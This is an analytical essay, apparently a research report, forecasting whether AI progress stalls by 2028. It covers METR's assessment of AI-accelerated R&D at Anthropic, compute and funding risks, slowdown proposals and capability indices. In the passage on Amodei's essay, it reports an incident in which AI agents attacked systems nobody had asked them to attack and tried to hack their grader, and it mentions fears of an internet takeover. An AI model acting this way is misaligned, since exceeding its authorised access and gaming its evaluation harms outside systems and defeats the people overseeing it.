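2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts with a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
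|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 96 months | 186 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | the same time | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 29% less time | 1.5 months | 17 months |

Progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it if r is above 1, but if r is below 1, progress continues and its growth rate gradually falls.

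Dividing the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor by that of research effort gives a rough estimate of r for AI. If effort has grown threefold a year, a 1.6-fold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 0.4, a 2.7-fold gain implies 0.9 and a tenfold gain implies 2.1. All three gains are serious estimates of algorithmic progress, so the data don't show whether AI is above or below the threshold. Forethought settled on a doubling of efficiency every six months, or fourfold a year, and concluded that efficiency had probably outpaced effort. Its estimate of r is higher because it measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field, which has grown more slowly than staff at the leading companies.

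Forethought names two obstacles to a runaway acceleration on fixed chips. The chips limit how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute is fixed, doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.4 times as much research, and r has to exceed 2, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. The threshold falls back to 1 if better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as they reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers.

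### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can speed up research without doing all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was already speeding up research there. A small METR team carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic turned down a small number of the team's requests for data.

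The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

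METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may well have kept growing, but steady growth can't explain an acceleration. METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR tentatively estimates AI's share at about 80 per cent (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that this would soon change.

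METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would be a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. This supports the argument from several inputs for the period up to about the end of October 2027. METR isn't confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that publishing the evidence "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He also called it commercially sensitive. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.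 According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

Even the published figure is less certain than its interval suggests. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica reports. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions an earlier figure of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. METR also warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

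thezvi argues that those unreleased models rule out a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace, a pattern that the public models alone could suggest. If that is right, the acceleration has lasted longer than one lucky release would explain, but the evidence comes from a few models that only Anthropic and METR have been able to examine.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review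 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why a doubling may need researchers to be ten times as fast

Doubling researchers' speed does not double the pace of AI progress, because researchers are only one input. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster they would have to work to double that pace. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

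The calculation begins with effective compute. If training compute stays on its old trend, algorithmic efficiency has to supply all the extra growth:

overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × speed-up of efficiency gains

Here s is the share of past growth that came from better algorithms. To double the overall pace, efficiency gains must come three times as fast if s is one half, or 2.5 times as fast if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

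Efficiency gains depend on both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on trend, research output rises only with the square root of labour. Doubling the pace of efficiency gains then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Diminishing returns raise the figure further. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new gain takes more work. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI assistance must keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates that the labour speed-up needed today is perhaps tenfold, though it could be much more or less.

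Tenfold here means that every researcher thinks, reads, writes and does everything else ten times as fast. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way and duplicate work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration through hiring, however many people it hired.

The table shows that the result depends heavily on the size of the overall speed-up. It assumes that algorithms supplied half of past growth and leaves out the final step for diminishing returns. The last column gives the result if Anthropic also raised its experiment compute above the old trend by the same factor as labour.

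| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of efficiency gains | Labour speed-up, experiment compute on trend | Labour speed-up, experiment compute raised as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The last column is similar to an objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute, since ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Using a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli calculates that with the extra compute, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that does not rule out this explanation. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives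 rather than measuring it.

Cotra points out that a tenfold speed-up is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, twice the estimate for an earlier model a few months before. But Infobae notes that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and coarse questions.

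Such answers are hard to trust because people can misjudge even whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports that the tools made them 19 per cent slower, but that they afterwards believed the tools had saved them 20 per cent of their time. The tools have improved greatly since. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying in February 2026 that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, though the new data were too weak to show by how much.

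The amount of code written is easier to count but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that under standard economic models the increase still implies that researchers are working more than twice as fast, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

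A two- to tenfold labour speed-up fits most of this evidence, and the lower half of that range fits better with a 1.4-fold acceleration or with extra experiment compute. Cotra writes that if the higher figures are right and the feedback compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require the gains from automation to keep outweighing diminishing returns, and one year of accelerated progress at one company is too short a record to show that they will.

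### What agents can and can't do in research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives detailed estimates of how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed at research tasks without human help.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users. When one step in a project improves much more than the others, people spend most of their time on the slow steps, and the whole project speeds up less than that step does.

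OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. A team that would accept the first trade expects 60 per cent of its members with agents to achieve as much as the whole team without them. By this measure, agents multiply the team's labour by 1.7, far less than tenfold. The gap is even wider than it looks, because it takes more than ten people to match one person working ten times as fast. These answers are no more reliable than Anthropic's polls, but they show how much the result depends on the wording of the question.

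Agents have also done poorly on research without a clear measure of success. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging and may have favoured their own approach, and two cases are very few. Still, faster programming won't fix poor judgement about which ideas to pursue.

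Agents have improved very quickly at tasks that a program can score. Tom's Hardware reports that in an Anthropic test of how much models can speed up training code, the best result rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The second result suggests that agents are also improving at loosely defined work, at least within programming.

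### Whether automation moves the limit to compute

To replace threefold annual growth in human labour, AI assistance would have to multiply researchers' work by another factor of nine over two years. That may be too much to expect, but a smaller gain would keep progress close to its trend, because even a complete freeze in labour would reduce effective compute growth over that time by only a tenth to a fifth. A shortage of researchers is therefore unlikely to make AI progress level off by the end of 2028.

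Unlike human researchers, however, automated ones need chips to come up with ideas as well as to test them. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. That figure had risen by 62 per cent in a month, and at that pace it would pass $780,000 a day within a year. The top tenth of researchers by usage already used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but every chip that runs an agent is unavailable for experiments, training and customers.

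More labour would also do little to make up for a stall in compute. Suppose that all compute stopped growing and that r is 1. To keep effective compute growing 12-fold a year, efficiency alone would have to grow that fast. If labour and experiment compute were equally important, labour would have to grow 144-fold a year. If better algorithms also reduced the compute needed for experiments 12-fold a year, labour would only have to grow 12-fold, and AI researchers could supply that growth if the compute needed to run them fell at the same rate. This software-only acceleration depends on small experiments reliably predicting what works in the largest models. OpenAI found with GPT-4.5 that many ideas that worked at small scale failed at large scale, which suggests that small experiments are often a poor guide.

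For the next two years, automation thus removes the limit set by the number of human researchers, while increasing the need for compute. It could still speed up progress a great deal while chips remain plentiful, as it appears to have done at Anthropic. But research labour, like training data, now depends more on compute than it did when people did all the research.

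## Whether the inputs could stall together

Training data and automated research both now need computing power, and every input costs money that AI companies raise from the same customers and investors. These links weaken the argument's third premise, that if one input stalled, the others would keep growing. Even a small chance of a shock that hits every input makes a joint stall much more likely.

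### How a shared cause changes the odds

Lindy's law gives the AI trend as a whole a 2/9 chance (22 per cent) of stalling within two years. If each of the four inputs has the same chance and they are independent, the chance that all four stall in that time is 0.24 per cent and the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

Now suppose that part of each input's 22 per cent comes from a shock, such as a financial crisis, that would stall all four at once. If the shock has a 10 per cent chance, each input needs a 13.6 per cent chance of stalling for its own reasons when there is no shock, which keeps its total at 22 per cent. The chance that all four stall becomes

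0.10 + 0.90 × 0.136⁴ ≈ 0.10

or about 10 per cent. That is 40 times the independent figure, although no single input has become more likely to stall.

| Chance of a shared shock | All four inputs stall | At least one stalls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 62% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 57% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 22% (the only cause of stalls) | 22% | 22% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance of a stall in any of the inputs. But with other starting figures of this size, nearly all the risk of a joint stall still comes from the shared shock. The last column moves the other way, because stalls that happen together leave more periods with no stall. Shared causes therefore weaken the argument only if inputs that keep growing can make up for one that has stalled. If a single stall were enough to level off progress, shared causes would make a levelling-off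 less likely.

The inputs can also stall together without an outside shock. Suppose each input still has a 22 per cent chance of stalling overall, but a stall in compute gives each of the other three a 50 per cent chance. The probability that all four stall is then 2/9 × (½)³, or 2.8 per cent, more than ten times what it would be if the inputs were independent.

METR expects no input to be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic before about November 2027. This forecast is reassuring about gradual shortages but much less so about sudden shocks.

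### Money

AI companies pay for chips, expert-written data and salaries with revenue and with money from investors who expect that revenue to grow. 80,000 Hours puts the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at around $100 billion, after threefold growth in 2024 and 4.7-fold growth in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue grew at a rate of 5.5-fold a year.

Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish before listing its shares in November 2026, show how quickly an AI company's finances can change. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss for the nine months was about $104 billion, but most of that came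 from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and derivatives, not from running the business.

Revenue growth of 47 per cent in a quarter is a sharp slowdown from the quarter before, when revenue more than doubled. If that rate continued for a year, revenue would still grow 4.6-fold, slightly faster than Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is close to saturation, which would slow growth further.

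Anthropic would then have trouble paying for the computing power it has promised to buy. Its purchase and lease commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure, total $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments. The commitments run until 2045, so Anthropic doesn't need the money soon, but Understanding AI calculates that recouping the spending would take annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. However, Anthropic had more cash at the end of June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

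If investors lost confidence in AI, companies would probably first cut spending that no long contract commits them to, such as computing capacity rented for short periods. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic named $5 billion of such capacity as a main cause of its third-quarter loss, because it costs much more than capacity under multiyear contracts. Companies could also stop hiring, buy fewer expert-written tasks and put off new data centres, and they would have a reason to move chips from experiments and training to serving paying customers.

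If funding fell sharply, growth in research labour and data could stall within months, while the number of installed chips kept rising until builders finished the sites already under construction. The long contracts that protect the supply of compute would deepen the cuts to labour and data, since a company with fixed payments for chips has less left to spend on them.

Some developers depend less on outside investors than others. Google and Meta have large profits from advertising, and 80,000 Hours thinks that if revenue growth stopped now, one of them or xAI would probably still attempt a $10 billion training run. But one more large run would fall far short of the trend, which requires budgets to keep multiplying.

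There was no sign of a collapse in confidence by the end of November 2026. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price of $83 in their first days of trading but were back at about $99 on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### Chips

A sudden loss of chip supply is possible because so few companies make the most advanced chips. 80,000 Hours reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the world's leading AI chips. TSMC depends on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

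In February 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 11 per cent for any two years, close to the probability of the shared shock in the example above. The risk may have changed since then.

An invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of new AI chips. Developers would still have the chips they had already installed. TSMC has already built in Arizona, and 80,000 Hours thinks factories in the United States could resume supply within a couple of years. In the meantime, better algorithms would still roughly double effective compute each year if hiring continued. But a war would probably also frighten investors, which would reduce funding for AI. Funding could instead rise if governments spent heavily on AI to gain a military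 advantage.

Export controls are a much weaker threat to the overall trend because they mainly change who gets the chips. American controls slow Chinese developers, but the leading models come from American companies, which can still buy the chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has asked Washington to go further and stop all sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also wants action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

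### Slowing down on purpose

Amodei made those requests in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026 which mainly argued that AI companies should deliberately slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

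He proposed three steps:

- Independent evaluators get the same kind of access to an AI company as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step. The second needs government support because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models, and wrote that progress would "still seem fast". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

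Several of Amodei's competitors agreed with him. According to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026), Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who favoured more controlled development.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day because he wanted to stay ahead of China. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive and thought it unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident.

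On 29 September the White House obtained a voluntary agreement from leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the agreement is not legally enforceable. None of its four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI.

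Anthropic has since slowed some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei still called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" but announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

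According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. Together they make up a few per cent of its 5,300 employees, though a larger share of its researchers. Small-scale research has continued.

These steps are too small to cause a stall. A six-week delay loses at most about 6 per cent of two years' progress, and Anthropic could make up some of it later because it would keep buying chips. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations of models away. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and less if researchers kept making progress with the previous model. Waits of 60 to 90 days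 would matter, because six of them would add up to 12 to 18 months.

Outsiders can't confirm even the small delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining and when it will start. Anthropic had also described the delay as a risk to investors a month earlier, in the documents for its share listing. Meanwhile, it released new models on 22 September and 9 November. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that evaluators aren't getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

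A binding slowdown by the end of 2028 would probably require a serious accident or a law that now lacks support in Washington. It could hold back several inputs at once, since a government can restrict training runs and automated research with the same rule. It would be the most direct way for the inputs to stall together, but also the easiest to reverse, because the chips and researchers would still be there.

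### How a slowdown in compute spreads

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would hold back capability. Their model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leads to the proportional rule that halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. It assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency A improves according to

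dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where E is experiment compute, β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ how much additional experiments help. When experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. This gives

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experiment compute)

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 per cent more training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, so the two kinds of compute matter almost equally.

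Continued hiring does surprisingly little to offset a slowdown in compute growth. When the model includes research labour, with OpenAI's staff still growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If research staff tripled each year and compute had been growing fourfold a year before the slowdown, the same formula would give a reduction of 36 per cent.

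They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, as reported in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept to its trend. The delay would be seven years for an 80 per cent success rate. Longer tasks and higher success rates are delayed more because models reach them later, after more years of slow growth.

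One test of the model compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate on logarithmic scales, but with some levelling off among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a slowdown in compute would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

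The recent trend is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality. The doubling time of the time horizon has fallen from about seven months to about four, which under this rule would require compute growth to have sped up by about 75 per cent. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker deliberately excluded that possibility by assuming that labour, human or automated, does not limit research. The delays they project are therefore best read as the effect of a compute slowdown if automated research adds nothing.

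METR itself expected a milder slowdown in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of the time horizon "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset this. It also expected AI to do a substantial part of AI research once the best models had time horizons of tens of hours. The best models have now reached that level, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this second prediction was about right.

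### Why several limits meet around 2030

Benjamin Todd argues in 80,000 Hours' survey that compute and the research workforce will both run into limits at about the same time, even without a shock. Even if companies could pay for ever larger training runs, they would still need TSMC to make the chips, and AI chips already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once they take up all of it, the number of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC can build factories, which depends on ASML's machines.

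Todd thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20 per cent a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, computing power for AI would then grow by about 50 per cent a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year before. Electricity could also run short. AI chips may use 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold expansion by 2030 would raise that to 40 per cent.

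Research labour faces a similar limit, since companies can't keep multiplying their staff. Todd thinks hiring can keep its pace until the end of the decade and will probably slow in the early 2030s. He expects two years' worth of progress to take three to five years if only compute growth slows, and five to seven if workforce growth slows as well. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, two years' progress would also take five to seven years if compute growth fell from three- or fourfold a year to 1.5-fold.

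The inputs are likely to reach their limits within a few years of one another because a single boom has driven the growth in all of them. AI spending has grown much faster than the world economy, AI chip output faster than total chip production, and the leading companies' staff faster than the field they hire from. This growth has to slow once AI takes up a large share of the available money, chips and workers.

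Todd therefore sees 2028 to 2032 as the "moment of truth". Either AI earns enough to pay for its next expansion and does enough research to make up for the shortage of researchers, or progress slows. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in compute to slow gradually, and Epoch AI's work on construction times supports this. The argument that the inputs could stall together is much stronger for the early 2030s than for the years before, because only the slowdown in compute is likely to have begun by the end of 2028.

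Companies could also overcome these limits if AI became valuable enough. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so they could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the past five years, and an AI industry with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for far more factories. If revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach $10 trillion in about four years. This reply depends on customers continuing to spend more, and they might not if they lost confidence in AI.

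### What could take over from stalled inputs

Todd also replies that new sources of progress keep appearing, as reasoning models did in 2024. He counts a new source every year or two and a more fundamental advance, such as the transformer, about once a decade.

But Todd adds the condition that computing power and research talent must keep growing. Both did in 2024, when only one use of compute was running into trouble. That precedent is good evidence that the field can get past a problem with one method or one input, but much weaker evidence that it could get past a funding crisis in which laboratories have fewer chips for experiments and stop hiring people to run them.

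Automated research is the more promising replacement. Around 2030, it could largely remove the limit set by the number of human researchers, but it would help less against a shortage of chips, which automated researchers need too. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait would deliberately weaken this replacement by keeping each new model out of the research that leads to the next.

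## Whether growing inputs keep producing more capable AI

Capability could level off even while all the inputs keep growing, because each improvement might need more input than the last. The argument's fourth premise assumes that this won't happen. The laws that relate training compute to a model's errors show steeply diminishing returns, but most tests of what models can do show steady or accelerating improvement.

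### Diminishing returns to compute

A scaling law relates a model's error in predicting text to the compute, parameters or data used in its training. The reducible error, the part that better training can remove, tends to fall as a power of training compute:

reducible error ∝ compute^(−p)

If p is 0.05, halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would take 8.6 years, and the error would fall by less than 8 per cent each year.

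In *The Scaling Paradox*, Toby Ord points out that scaling laws describe very poor returns, even though people often cite them as proof that scaling works. On this view, models improved so much largely because developers were willing to multiply their compute by enormous factors.

How poor the returns are depends on p. The figure of 0.05 comes from an early OpenAI estimate that treated all of the error as reducible. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted imply a p of about 0.15 for the reducible error alone. At that value, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute, or less than three years of compute growth.

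The main reply to Ord is that a small fall in error can bring a large gain in usable ability. Most words in a text are easy to predict, so the average error is a poor measure of how well a model predicts the few words that decide whether a proof or a program works. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that the time horizon rises by about 0.45 per cent for each extra 1 per cent of training compute. On that estimate, a millionfold increase in compute would lengthen the time horizon about 500-fold, for example from five minutes to a working week. If p is 0.05, the same increase would only halve the error.

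This only partly answers Ord's argument. By the same estimate, doubling the time horizon through training compute alone takes 4.7 times as much of it, which is nearly a year's growth at the present rate. Compute can therefore keep raising capability at a steady pace only if it keeps growing exponentially.

### How the measure shapes the curve

The table describes an invented series of AI models whose capability rises by 14 points a year on an index with no maximum. The third column gives their scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The last column gives the length of task they can do, assuming that this length doubles with every five points on the index.

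| Year | Capability index | Benchmark score | Task length, relative to year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 144 | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | 158 | 50% | 49 |
| 3 | 172 | 88% | 340 |
| 4 | 186 | 98% | 2,350 |

The same improvement can look like a straight line, a sigmoid or an exponential, depending on how it is measured. A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100, so the small gain in year 4 isn't evidence that progress has slowed. The jump in years 2 and 3 isn't evidence that progress sped up either. Benchmark designers usually choose questions that current models mostly fail, so new benchmarks start near the bottom of the curve, just before the steep part.

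Scores on several benchmarks are now at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. Later models can hardly improve on these scores, however capable they are.

Scores near the top also measure capability less precisely. In a simplified model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, one benchmark result places an AI system's capability at 161.6 index points, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95 per cent places it at 176, give or take 4. The curve of score against capability is about a fifth as steep at 95 per cent as at 50, so the same random error in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty about capability.

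### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any one benchmark by combining many of them. Ho and colleagues developed the method, which assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ the S-shaped function from 0 to 1. Because models and benchmarks overlap, a computer can estimate all the values together, much as an examiner could compare students who sat different but overlapping papers. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

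The index's calculation uses neither release dates nor compute, so its nearly straight rise over time is an empirical finding. But whether the rise looks straight depends on the choice of scale. Each point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so the odds have been growing exponentially. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that ratio, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the recent pace.

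The index rose linearly while the inputs grew exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so each further point requires multiplying compute by the same factor. On the paper's original scale, leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. Fivefold growth in compute accounts for about 0.27 of that, and better algorithms and data for about 0.30. If compute had stopped growing, the index would have risen a little more than half as fast. That share is very uncertain because the estimate for algorithms and data ranges from 0.1 to 0.5.

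Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, while the highest score among models without reasoning has risen by 6, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that the older approach alone would not have sustained the current pace, though developers also put less effort into it once reasoning worked.

The leading score was about 137 in September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month. At 14 points a year, a trend starting from the early reasoning model o1-mini would have reached 167 by November 2026, and one starting from o1 would have reached 169, so Fable 5.2 was about four to six months ahead of the trend.

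One or two models are too few to establish a new acceleration, and their scores change because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 in the November newsletter. Progress also varies by subject. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

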